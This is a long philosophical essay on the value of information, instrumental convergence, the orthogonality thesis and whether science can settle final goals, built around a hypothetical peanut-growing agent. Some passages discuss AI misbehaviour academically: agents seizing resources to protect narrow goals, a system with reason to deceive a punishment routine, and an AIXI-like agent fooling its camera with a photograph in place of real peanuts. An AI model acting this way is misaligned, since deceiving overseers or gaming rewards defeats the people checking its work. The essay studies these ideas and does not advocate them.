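Others had reached the result before Good. The philosopher Brian Skyrms found a proof in an unpublished two-page note by Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, and Savage included one in his 1954 book. Torsell argues that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson also anticipated it, in a 1931 paper on why we prefer probabilities based on more data. In one of her examples, a playing card is face down, and the chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3 in 13. Then someone notices a mark on its back and remembers that only a fifth of the marked cards are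 court cards, so the chance becomes 1 in 5. She showed that a gambler who bets repeatedly can expect to gain at least as much in total with more information as with less.

The theorem does not guarantee that testing will help on any particular occasion. There is a 4% chance that the peanut agent's soil is poor and the result is "good". In that case, the agent will withhold gypsum and lose 1.5 tonnes per hectare compared with not testing. Testing is better on average, given the probabilities the agent assigns before it sees the result.

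### When free information does harm

"Free" has to exclude every kind of cost. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, mention money, time and lost opportunities. If the laboratory charges nothing but takes so long that the agent misses the planting season, the test is not free.

Looking must also leave the world otherwise unchanged. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone who can read the plot of a crime novel before choosing between the novel and a biography. Knowing who the villain is would spoil the novel, so the extra information leaves the reader worse off. This problem arises only for agents that care about what they know, so it doesn't affect an agent that wants only peanuts.

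The peanut agent does have to worry about other agents that observe it. Suppose a neighbour will sell a field at a price based on average soil. If he sees the agent taking samples, he can infer that it will buy only if the soil is good, and he may raise the price. The agent would then have done better not to sample, even though the test was free. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists as one of the theorem's conditions that the agent's acts must not change the probabilities of the states, and notes that this condition can fail in games. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows that an agent may also end up worse off if it investigates before hearing from a better-informed party. A seed merchant, for example, might be less frank with a customer who had already run some tests.

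In an odder example from Schwarz, the harm comes from a prediction. A reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected you to look out of the window, or $2 in a white box if she expected you not to, and left the other box empty. You think the two predictions equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average by your original probabilities. If you do look, you become confident that she predicted it, so you take the black box. But she has already filled the boxes, and by your original probabilities the black box is worth only 50 cents on average. What you see through the window makes no difference. The example assumes that an agent should judge its acts by what they cause, which some decision theorists dispute.

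The theorem also depends on how the agent uses what it learns. If an agent completely believes every laboratory report and uses a test that is right only 70% of the time, it will withhold gypsum after each "good" result. Its expected yield will be 3.784 tonnes per hectare, compared with 3.88 if it ignored the test. An agent that used Bayes' rule would recognize that a "good" result was too weak to act on. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) cites a general result that, for a class of updating rules other than Bayes' rule, a more informative experiment always leads to a worse payoff in some decision.

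Ahmed and Salow argue that even a perfect user of Bayes' rule might do better not to look. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A glance only narrows the direction to three neighbouring positions. If the hand points at 53, the remaining possibilities are 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so the evidence favours "even" although the truth is odd. The same thing happens at every position. Someone offered a bet on odd and a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and returning a dollar if it wins, will always buy the losing one after looking.

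Anyone who knew which three positions their evidence left open could pick the middle one, but Ahmed and Salow answer that people may not know exactly what their evidence is. They don't claim to have settled whether this is so, only that Good's theorem is not a platitude if it depends on the answer. The problem hardly arises for an agronomist reading a printed laboratory report, since the possible results are distinct and she can tell which one she has. Much of science reports its results this way, and the theorem is secure in those cases.

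### Which experiments are better for every goal

Good's theorem compares having an experiment with having none, but a laboratory usually has to choose between experiments. The statistician David Blackwell showed exactly when it can rank them without knowing what its customers want.

Suppose a clerk copies out the results of the 90% test and reverses one in eight of them at random, so that the copies are right 80% of the time. Anyone with the originals could reverse one in eight at random themselves and then act just as they would have acted on the copies, so the originals are at least as useful for every goal. The same is true whenever one experiment is a degraded copy of another, though the original may be no better for some goals, such as that of the agent that leaves the field bare.

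Surprisingly, the converse also holds. If one experiment is at least as good as another for every possible goal, then the other must be a degraded copy of it. Blackwell (1951) proved this in *Comparison of Experiments* for cases with only two possible states, such as poor and good soil, and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with a proof for experiments with finitely many results and extended it to the rest. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a third equivalent condition, that every strategy an agent could carry out with the worse experiment is also available with the better one.

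But many pairs of experiments are not related in this way. Suppose the agent can choose between two new soil tests. A sensitive test always gives "poor" on poor soil but also gives "poor" on 40% of good soil. A strict test never gives "poor" on good soil but misses 40% of poor soil.

The peanut agent should want the sensitive test. After a "good" result it can be sure that the soil is good, so it can skip the gypsum, which would do harm there. This makes the test worth 0.072 tonnes per hectare, more than the 90% test is worth. The strict test is worth nothing to the agent, because a "good" result still leaves a 16 in 76 chance that the soil is poor, which is high enough that gypsum remains the better choice.

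A second agent, a hoarder, values peanuts but also likes having gypsum, and it values the gypsum needed for one hectare as much as one tonne of peanuts. Without a test, it keeps its gypsum. It will use the gypsum only if it is nearly sure that the soil is poor, and the sensitive test can't make it sure enough. The strict test can, and is worth the equivalent of 0.12 tonnes of peanuts per hectare to the hoarder. Since the two agents rank the tests in opposite orders, neither test can be a degraded copy of the other. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) states this consequence of Blackwell's theorem in general form.

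A scientist can tell both agents the error rates of each test without knowing their goals, but she can't name one test as better for both, because the better test differs between them. If she could afford to develop only one, she would have to know whose goal she was serving. Weber said that scientists cannot prove that their results are worth knowing. Blackwell's theorem makes part of that claim precise. It identifies when one test's result is at least as useful as another's for every goal, and shows that in all other cases the more useful result depends on the goal.

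A ranking of experiments that doesn't depend on the goal can be useful. Blackwell considered a population in which two characteristics each occur with a known frequency. An investigator wants to know whether they occur together as often as chance would predict or at some other specified rate. She can sample from any one of four groups: people with the first characteristic, people without it, people with the second, and people without the second. Sampling from the rarest group is the most informative choice whatever she will use the answer for, and sampling from the most common is the least informative. She usually can't rank the other two without knowing more about her purpose.

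Whether an experiment is worth doing also depends on what the agent already believes. An agent that wants only peanuts but thinks there is an 80% chance that the soil is poor would spread gypsum whatever the 90% test showed, so it shouldn't buy that test. Two agents who disagree about whether a study is worth doing may therefore have the same goal but different beliefs about the facts.

### The price of water

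An agent can also calculate the value of an instrumental goal, and an experiment can change that value. Suppose the peanut agent has 100 hectares of land and 240 megalitres of water (a megalitre is a million litres). An irrigated hectare uses 4 megalitres and yields 5 tonnes, while a dry hectare yields 2 tonnes. The agent has enough water to irrigate 60 hectares, so its crop is 60 × 5 + 40 × 2 = 380 tonnes.

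One more megalitre of water would let the agent irrigate another quarter of a hectare. Irrigating a dry hectare adds 3 tonnes of peanuts, so the extra water is worth 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 tonnes. Economists call this the water's shadow price. It is the most the agent should be willing to give up per megalitre for a little more water, even if there is none for sale.

Then a field trial shows that the irrigated yield is really 6 tonnes. The agent's final goal hasn't changed, but one more megalitre is now worth (6 − 2) ÷ 4 = 1.0 tonne. If it can buy water at a price equal to 0.9 tonnes of peanuts per megalitre, it should now buy the 160 megalitres it needs to irrigate the rest of its land, for a net gain of 16 tonnes. Before the trial, it would have expected to lose 0.15 tonnes on each megalitre it bought. If nobody will sell it water, it should irrigate the same 60 hectares as before, so the trial doesn't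 affect its decision for now, although it can expect a bigger crop.

This is the clearest sense in which science informs an agent's values. The agent can calculate the value of water from its goal and the facts about the farm, and it would be making a mistake if it still traded 2 tonnes of peanuts for a megalitre. The value also depends on what else the agent has. Once it has 400 megalitres, it can irrigate all its land, so more water is worth nothing unless it gets more land.

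### Why agents with different goals want the same things

Water would also be worth something to a cotton grower, or to a charity that wanted to house refugees in the valley. Its value would differ for each, but would rarely be zero. The reason is close to the one behind Good's theorem. An agent with more water can do everything it could do before, by leaving the extra unused, and some new things as well. Adding options to a list never makes the best one worse, whatever standard the agent uses to rank them. Information also adds options, in the form of conditional plans such as "spread gypsum only if the result is 'poor'".

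Bostrom calls the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because those goals help with many different final goals in many situations. He lists survival, protection of the final goal, better reasoning, better technology and more resources, and he expects agents to value many kinds of information for the same reason as better reasoning. He credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with pioneering work on the idea. In 2008 Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would have certain "basic drives" unless someone deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom accepts the underlying idea but thinks "drive" suggests an urge. It would be odd to say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, for example, when they do it because not filing would interfere with most of their other plans.

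Agents with opposite goals can want some of the same things. The agent that wants the fewest peanuts leaves its own field bare, so it has no use for water there. But it could use money to buy other people's peanut farms and close them. Both it and the peanut agent would also want a good map of where peanuts grow.

The argument about longer lists shows only that extra resources and knowledge do no harm when getting them uses up nothing and no one else reacts to them. To show that an agent will seek them out, we also need the claim that their benefits will outweigh the effort and resources needed to get them. Bostrom gives several cases in which they won't. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in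 *AGI Safety Literature Review*, list much the same shared goals as Bostrom and note that exceptions are most likely where other agents' actions depend on what the agent is like.

A limited final goal does not necessarily limit what an agent will seek. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then to check again. Each check would help less than the last, but if nothing else was worth doing and checking had no downside, the agent would have no reason to stop. An agent that cared only about peanuts in a single field could likewise use the rest of the world to protect that field.

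This reasoning applies to goals that are only about how the world turns out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions also allow an agent to care about how it acts. Its utility could be the size of the crop if it took no water without permission, and zero otherwise. Such an agent would be consistent, and it would have a reason not to steal water. So consistency alone doesn't make agents converge on taking whatever is useful. The peanut agent would take whatever is useful because we have supposed that it cares only about the number of peanuts.

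Even if nearly every intelligent agent wants knowledge, it doesn't follow that knowledge is worth wanting for its own sake. The peanut agent and the charity would both want a survey of the valley's groundwater only as a means to their other goals. They could pay the same hydrologist and accept all of her figures, and would then compete for the same water.

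## The orthogonality thesis and why it fits with goal-directed science

Bostrom argued that an agent need not change its final goal as it becomes more intelligent. By his argument, the peanut agent could keep hiring experts and learning from them until it knew more science, and reasoned better, than any person, and still have the same goal. Many people would instead expect it to have realized by then that the goal was not worth pursuing and to have chosen a better one.

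### The claim and its exceptions

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from 2012, is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that an agent could pair "more or less any final goal" with almost any degree of intelligence. If we plotted the two on axes at right angles, which is what "orthogonal" means, nearly every point on the graph would describe an agent that could exist.

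Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which takes skill at prediction and planning. It doesn't include the ability to tell whether a goal is worth having. He illustrates the difference with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pains and pleasures on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning, which is enough to make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon dispute this narrow use of the word.

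The narrow definition of intelligence doesn't by itself make the thesis true. It might have turned out that nobody could plan well beyond a certain point without, say, curiosity or concern for other people. Then a very intelligent agent that wanted only peanuts would be impossible even under that definition.

"More or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal also has to be connected to an agent's decisions to count as the agent's goal. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

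Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) gives a fuller list of exceptions and says that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, or wanting to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Another example is wanting to prove the Gödel statement of the cleverer being the agent might become, which is, roughly, a true sentence that the cleverer being's system of reasoning cannot prove. He also excludes goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, for instance because it needs twenty years to check what its goal is. He does not exclude impossible goals, since an agent can still work hard at them.

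The peanut goal passes both tests. It is short, and it doesn't mention the agent.

### Possible, no harder, or likely

Writers use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of different strengths. The weakest is that a highly intelligent peanut agent is possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article edited by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, calls this the weak form. Its strong form is that pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it.

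If a peanut agent could exist only with some defect, the weak form of the orthogonality thesis would still be true, but the strong form would be false. For example, the agent might need a blind spot that stopped it from noticing how pointless peanuts are, and that blind spot might make it worse at thinking about everything else.

Even the strong form is only about how hard the agent would have to think, and leaves open how hard it would be to build. Bostrom notes that his thesis doesn't imply that someone who knew how to make a superintelligent agent could easily give it a chosen goal. He thought a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build in than human-like values. Armstrong addresses what people could build, and argues that if they could build human-level AI at all, there would be very little restriction on its final goals.

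The orthogonality thesis does not imply the much stronger claim that intelligent agents are likely to have strange goals. A vast number of goals may be possible even if engineers' methods lead to only a few of them. Armstrong says that particular people will build the first such systems by particular methods, and will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that intelligence alone will not guarantee good goals. Evidence about which goals training tends to produce is therefore much more relevant to the stronger claim than to the thesis.

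### The case for it

One argument for the orthogonality thesis is that human beings, who have nearly the same brain structure, make up a tiny part of the variety of possible minds, so our sense of what any mind would want is a poor guide. This is a good reason to distrust the intuition that a clever agent must tire of peanuts. But as a positive argument for the thesis it seems to prove too much, because the same reasoning would imply that brilliant minds could believe 2 + 2 = 5.

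Arbital raises this objection and answers that an agent that gets sums wrong will miscount its sacks and misjudge its yields whatever it wants, while wanting peanuts doesn't cause such errors. Evidence also affects beliefs and goals differently. An agent that thinks the sky is green has reason to check, and to change its mind if its camera shows blue, but an agent that wants peanuts doesn't expect to get more of them by making that desire depend on a camera reading.

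A second argument supports the strong form of the thesis. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every peanut we grew, we would have no special trouble working out how to grow them. We would study soil and water, and we would keep feeding ourselves in the meantime. An agent that wanted peanuts for their own sake would face the same questions, so its thinking need be no harder than ours. Arbital makes this argument with paperclips.

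A sceptic could object that people would be drawing on curiosity and other motives that the peanut agent lacks. But the agent needs only to see that research will lead to more peanuts. If we can see that studying electricity would eventually lead to more peanuts, an equally capable agent can see it too. This assumes that understanding the use of research can take the place of curiosity, which Arbital claims only for some agent designs.

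Armstrong asks what would have to be true for the thesis to be false. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that maximises a reward signal, whatever the signal rewards. No computer could run AIXI, so he imagines giving an agent of that kind the job of designing a peanut agent that could exist in our world. Anyone who thinks such a peanut agent cannot exist must say that this designer would fail, and that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail too. They must also say that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. Armstrong finds these claims very hard to believe, but he says they all follow from denying that the agent can exist, so the length of the list is not extra evidence.

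A further difficulty with AIXI, as Arbital points out, is that a computable version can have goals only about its sensory input, such as a reward signal. If we rewarded it whenever a camera counted more peanuts, it would try to raise the count, and holding a photograph of peanuts in front of the lens might work just as well as growing them. So AIXI is good evidence that a powerful planner can pursue many different rewards, but weaker evidence that it can have a final goal about real peanuts.

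For agents that people might build, Armstrong begins with the range of human goals, which already includes those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. People will also pursue almost anything instrumentally if someone threatens or pays them. He suggests building the threat into the machine, with a simple routine that checks progress towards a goal and punishes the rest of the system when it falls short. Such a system would grow peanuts if that were the imposed goal, but at first its final goal would be to avoid punishment, giving it reason to deceive the routine. More speculatively, he thinks that a system resembling a human would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as hostages sometimes adopt their captors' aims.

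His best argument is against the idea that all very intelligent agents would converge on a few goals. An agent that wanted peanuts would do all it could to pass that goal on to a cleverer successor it was designing. For convergence to hold, nearly every such designer would have to fail, even if it knew the successor's goal might change and tried to prevent that. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. He concedes that the argument works less well against the milder idea that very intelligent agents couldn't have some kinds of goal.

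According to Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano assigns a significant probability, though not the greatest one, to the milder idea that only some goals can remain stable in a powerful agent that reflects on itself. For example, trainers may be able to check a goal properly only if it concerns the agent's own sense data. In that case, it might be feasible to build a superhuman maximiser of peanut-counter readings but not a superhuman maximiser of peanuts. Human values might be out of reach for the same reason, so it would not be reassuring if the thesis failed in this way.

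### Agents that trade their goals away

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) offers a counterexample in which an intelligent agent changes its own goal to influence others. The counterexample builds on the exception Bostrom had already allowed for trustworthy trading partners.

Suppose a cotton grower will lend the peanut agent his well this year if it promises to water his cotton next year. Using the well would add 14 tonnes of peanuts to the agent's harvest, and keeping the promise would lose it 5. Once the agent has used the well, it would do better to break its promise. The grower expects this, so he refuses. But if the agent could visibly alter its utility function so that breaking the promise counted as badly as losing 6 tonnes, the grower could trust it. The agent would then gain 9 tonnes overall,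 so the change is worth making even by its old goal.

An agent can gain in this way only if it cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its utility function. An agent far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to bother. At the other extreme, Miller and colleagues imagine many equally advanced agents competing for scarce resources, where falling slightly behind means death. Each can gain a little by giving more weight to being a good ally or a dangerous enemy, and less to its original goal. Unless they agree on a limit, the survivors may end up with almost the same utility function and hardly any interest in peanuts.

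A series of such bargains can reverse a goal. Suppose the peanut agent allies itself with an agent that wants only cashews, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both nuts. They then meet a third agent that loves cashews, hates peanuts, and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. If peace would produce enough extra cashews, accepting serves their new goal. The former peanut agent now wants peanuts destroyed, although each change served the goal it had at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that a careful agent would guard against this by accepting only changes that also served its earlier goals.

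Whether this refutes the thesis depends on what "freely vary" means. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong thesis, that more or less any intelligence and goal are compatible in any environment, from a weak one, that each such pair is compatible in at least one environment. (Arbital uses the same two words for a different distinction.) They say their examples count against only the strong thesis. The examples do not rule out a superintelligent peanut agent, and they accept that an AI could have a goal as pointless as making paperclips.

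The examples also don't show that facts can correct a final goal. The agent learned that its neighbour would trust it only if it changed, but nothing it learned suggested that peanuts were not worth having. If rivals force it to give up peanuts or die, they select for another goal without giving any argument against the old one.

### Why better science can leave the goal alone

We can see why the thesis fits with goal-directed science by separating the parts of a decision. An agent that maximises expected utility gives each action *a* the score

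V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(s).

Here *s* is a possible outcome, P(s | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(s) is how much the agent wants it. All the agronomy is in P, and the interest in peanuts is in U. The agent's decision then involves four steps:

1. The agent has a model of the world, which gives the probabilities.
2. It runs an experiment and updates them by Bayes' rule, which doesn't mention U.
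3. It works out the scores again with the new probabilities and the old U.
4. It takes the action with the highest score, which may not be the one it would have taken before.

This is why the peanut agent and the agent that wanted the fewest peanuts could draw the same conclusion from a soil test and then do opposite things. If we swapped the peanut agent's utility function for the other agent's, we wouldn't need to repeat the soil test.

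Arbital describes such an agent as asking only how many peanuts a plan would produce and which plan would produce a large number, which are both questions of fact. This assumes much less than Hume's claim that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is". Even if moral truths did follow from facts, the agent could answer both questions without drawing the moral conclusions, just as we can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether we ought to go outside.

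Armstrong's example of an Oracle goes further by putting the two components in separate machines. An Oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. We could connect it to a much simpler agent that wants peanuts. The simple agent would ask about each plan and choose the one with the best forecast, and together they would be a superintelligent peanut agent. So Armstrong argues that if such an agent is impossible, Oracles are impossible too. Someone who believes in convergence could accept that Oracles are impossible and say that any system able to answer such questions would have its own goals and might refuse to help, but they would have to explain why forecasting a crop requires any particular goal.

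The separation has limits. The goal still affects which experiments the agent runs, and so which facts it learns, as with the hoarder and the strict soil test. Many real systems, including neural networks, also have no separate part that we could label U, as Armstrong says of several designs. The equation shows that better knowledge *can* leave a goal unchanged, but not that learning will do so in every machine.

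### Exploring first and choosing a goal later

An agent can do its science before it receives its goal. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that first explores an unfamiliar environment without any reward. The agent then receives a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and must plan using only the data it has already collected.

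They proved that this can work for any number of reward functions. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For each state of the environment, learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is good at getting there.
2. Follow these policies at random many times and record what happens.
3. Use the records to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.
4. When a reward function arrives, find a good policy for it using those estimates.

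The agent can ignore states that no policy is likely to reach, since they make little difference to any plan. With enough data, its estimates then predict the total reward of every policy to within some small error ε. This holds for any reward function, whether it rewards growing peanuts, growing cotton or keeping the field bare. Suppose the agent picks a policy whose estimated reward is within ε of the highest estimate. The true best policy may be up to ε better than predicted and the chosen one up to ε worse, so the agent loses at most 3ε compared with the best policy.

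Exploring without knowing the goal in advance takes more data. With *S* states, exploring for every possible reward takes about *S* times as much data as learning to maximise one known reward. Jin and colleagues showed that no method can avoid that extra factor if it has to work for all rewards. On a farm with 50 distinguishable states, that means very roughly fifty times as many trials as an agent would need if it already knew it wanted peanuts.

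The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and fixed probabilities of moving between states at each step. The agent can see which state it is in, and it acts in episodes of fixed length with a fresh start after each one. A farmer who poisons the soil in the first season, by contrast, must live with it in the second. The reward also has to depend on things the agent recorded. If its description of the farm left out the peanuts, it could not learn from its data how to get more of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024) extends the same two phases beyond small tables of states, but still measures success over a specified set of reward functions.

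### What competence at many goals requires

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals. They proved that its behaviour contains an approximate model of its environment, accurate enough to predict what each action would do.

The goals in the proof are sequences of smaller ones, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent must be able to take on any of a large set of goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. If an action really leads to a certain result with probability *p*, anyone who can observe the agent's choices can estimate that probability with an error of at most

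√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If an event has an even chance of happening and the agent fails 10% of the time, the error in the recovered probability is at most about 0.11 when the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 0.05 when it can handle 201. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover, because an agent can do well on most goals without knowing much about those events.

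The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. Suppose we ask a farming agent to sow a hundred seeds and make one of two forecasts come true, either that at most thirty will sprout or that more than thirty will. If the agent is competent, we can learn something from its choice about how likely seeds are to sprout. We could narrow our estimate by changing the threshold, without looking inside the agent.

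Richens and colleagues also tried this on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption of the proof. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and fully observable, that its probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions and covers less general agents. The original theorem also excludes agents that only need to achieve the right outcome with their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect behaviour at such goals need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Their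 theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

The theorem is about an agent that will pursue whichever goal it is given. The peanut agent has one final goal, and might follow a fixed routine that works for peanuts and reveals little else. But growing peanuts in a changing world involves finding water, mending pumps and dealing with neighbours. An agent that could take on any such task when it was useful would be more like the general agents in the proof. Once it had an accurate model of its surroundings, the same model could be used to plan for growing cotton.

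Both results support the claim that knowledge can serve goals it was not collected for. They don't show which final goals an agent will come to have, because in both cases someone else supplies the goal.

### Knowing better and not caring

None of this settles whether the peanut goal is a mistake, which depends on whether there are moral truths of the kind realists believe in. Whether learning of the mistake would change the agent depends on how moral judgment is connected to motivation. Motivational internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby moved, at least somewhat, to do it. Externalists think a person can make that judgment sincerely and feel no pull towards the act at all.

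The two questions give four combinations. For the realist row, suppose that one of the moral truths is that peanuts are not worth maximising.

| | Internalism | Externalism |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral realism** | The goal is a mistake. If the agent sincerely judges that it ought to stop, it will be moved to some extent to stop. It may never make that judgement. | The goal is a mistake. The agent may know this perfectly well and not care. |
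| **No moral realism** | There is no such mistake to discover. A sincere moral judgement would still move the agent, but intelligence need not lead it to make one. | There is no such mistake to discover. Even if the agent had moral opinions, they might not move it. |

The orthogonality thesis can be true in all four cases. In the top-right case, scientists might be able to prove that the peanut goal is wrong, and the agent could check the proof, agree with it, and still keep planting peanuts. So the thesis doesn't show that science can't determine whether a goal is wrong, and a successful science of morality wouldn't refute the thesis.

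A contradiction requires the top left case and a further premise, that enough intelligence in Bostrom's sense always brings knowledge of the moral truth. A sufficiently intelligent peanut agent would then know that it ought to stop, and that knowledge would motivate it to stop. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) calls this the motivating belief objection.

Bostrom has several answers to the objection that moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them. Hume thought that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, which would defeat the objection, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on his being right. An agent might also want peanuts strongly enough to override whatever its moral beliefs made it want. This is a fair reply, since internalists usually claim only that a moral judgement moves people somewhat. But it allows for an agent that wants peanuts overwhelmingly,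 not one that wants only peanuts, because the agent would still feel a slight pull towards doing right.

His better answer is to reject the premise about knowledge. An agent could be excellent at prediction and planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truths fully. He adds that it may be possible to build a powerful system with nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires. Philosophical Disquisitions expects committed realists to reject the reply about overriding desires, but finds the reply about knowledge harder to defeat. It recommends acting as if the orthogonality thesis were true while the matter is uncertain.

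Arbital identifies a stronger form of internalism that would contradict the thesis more directly. It holds that what is right must, by definition, motivate anyone who understands it. Suppose a peanut agent could predict every verdict of an ethics committee but was moved by none of them. Defenders of this view would have to say that the agent didn't truly understand the verdicts or that it had some hidden defect. If the supposed lack of understanding never made the agent's predictions worse, it is hard to see how an experiment could detect it.

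Watching the agent wouldn't tell us whether its goal was justified either. It chooses plans by the number of peanuts they produce and never considers whether peanuts are worth producing. Its success would therefore be evidence about farming, but not evidence against morality.

To establish the contradiction, the realist also has to show both that the peanut agent would discover moral truths and that knowing them would motivate it. If moral truths are ordinary facts, for instance about what makes conscious creatures flourish, then a good enough scientist could probably discover them, and so could the peanut agent. But it is then less obvious why knowing them should motivate an agent that has never cared whether anybody flourishes. If instead nobody can grasp moral truths without being motivated by them, it is less obvious that skill at growing peanuts would ever lead an agent to grasp them.

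## The view that science can settle final goals too

In *The Moral Landscape*, subtitled "How Science Can Determine Human Values", Sam Harris argues that moral truths are facts about what makes conscious creatures flourish or suffer, and that scientists could discover them. If he is right, scientists could tell the peanut agent both how to grow peanuts and whether they are worth growing.

### Harris's argument

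Harris (2024), in *Facts & Values*, restated the case for his podcast. We can set it out in five steps:

1. Something can have value only if it makes an actual or possible difference to the experience of some conscious being.
2. The worst possible misery for everyone is bad, and moving away from it towards well-being is better.
3. What conscious beings experience depends on the laws of nature, their brains and the world around them.
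4. So it is a matter of fact which actions lead towards misery and which towards well-being.
5. So questions of value have right and wrong answers, which scientists could in principle find.

Few people would dispute the third and fourth steps. If two people were alone on earth and took turns hitting each other in the face with a rock, they would be worse off than if they cooperated. Harris compares all possible experiences to a landscape with peaks of flourishing and valleys of misery. There may be many peaks, just as there are many healthy diets, but there are far more ways to live badly, as there are to eat badly. People may never work out the best route for eight billion people, but Harris points out that questions in economics can also be very hard, and that doesn't show they have no answers.

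To defend the first step, he asks us to imagine a box containing a source of value that could never affect anyone's experience. He says the contents would be the least valuable things in the universe, because nobody could care about them. Anyone who claimed to care would only be pretending, like someone who claimed to believe that 2 + 2 = 5.

But the peanut agent would pay to fill that box. If it could seal a million tonnes of peanuts in a vault on a lifeless planet, where no one would ever find them, it would count them like any others. An agent that spends its whole fortune on such a vault does care about the peanuts. Harris could answer that caring takes feeling, and that the agent may only be steering the world towards peanuts. That would save the first step by narrowing the meaning of "care", but it still wouldn't cover every human case. G. E. Moore asked readers to compare a beautiful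 world with an ugly one, neither of which anybody would ever see. He seems to have sincerely thought it better that the beautiful one should exist, though many philosophers disagreed with him.

Harris says that nobody can coherently doubt the second step, because if "bad" means anything, it applies to the worst possible misery for everyone. The philosopher Thomas Nagel largely agreed in a review, which Harris (2011) quotes with approval in *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*. Nagel thought universal happiness was obviously better than universal misery, just as elephants are obviously larger than mice. But he also thought this was simply true and needed no physical fact to make it true. Someone who follows Nagel can accept the second step as a moral truth that people recognise by reflection, without experiments.

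The second step also leaves much open. Someone could agree that universal misery is the worst outcome and still think that peanuts have a little value of their own, which only the first step rules out. The second step doesn't establish how to compare outcomes between the extremes either. Suppose a valley could support either 100 people with a well-being of 8 each, on some agreed scale, or 300 people with a well-being of 3 each. The larger population would have the higher total, 900 against 800, but the lower average. Scientists could supply all of these numbers without showing whether the total or the average matters.

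In *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, Harris (2014) compares such puzzles to Zeno's paradoxes, which seemed to prove that motion was impossible until mathematicians learned to sum infinite series. But people knew the paradoxes must contain a mistake because they could already see that things moved, whereas nobody can see the right answer about the valley in that way.

### The comparison with health

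Harris groups his critics' objections into three: science gives us no basis for valuing well-being, it can't show that someone who doesn't care about well-being is wrong, and nobody can define or measure well-being rigorously. He replaces "well-being" with "health" and "morality" with "medicine". The same objections would then show that there can be no science of medicine, which is absurd.

He argues convincingly that scientists can judge what harms well-being without having a unit for it. Doctors have no unit of health, and what counts as healthy varies from person to person. Most people needn't worry if they can jump only 30 inches, but a basketball player who has always jumped 40 has reason to worry if he suddenly can't jump higher than 30. Doctors can still say with confidence that smallpox is unhealthy. In the same way, scientists can know that drying up a village's wells will harm the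 villagers.

The comparison helps him less with the value of well-being. As Weber pointed out, medicine takes the value of life for granted. A jockey who starves himself to make the weight for a race may accept everything his doctor says about the damage and still care more about winning. Nothing in medicine shows that he should put his health first.

Harris also uses "science" in its broad sense. He says a plumber who pressure-tests a pipe is running an experiment, and he wants "science" to cover our best effort to understand reality at every level. He admits that his book's subtitle has become "an albatross", and complains that many people think of science mainly in terms of academic titles, budgets and architecture. He says readers who accept moral truths but won't call the search for them a science are making a semantic choice that doesn't affect his argument.

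### What follows for the peanut agent

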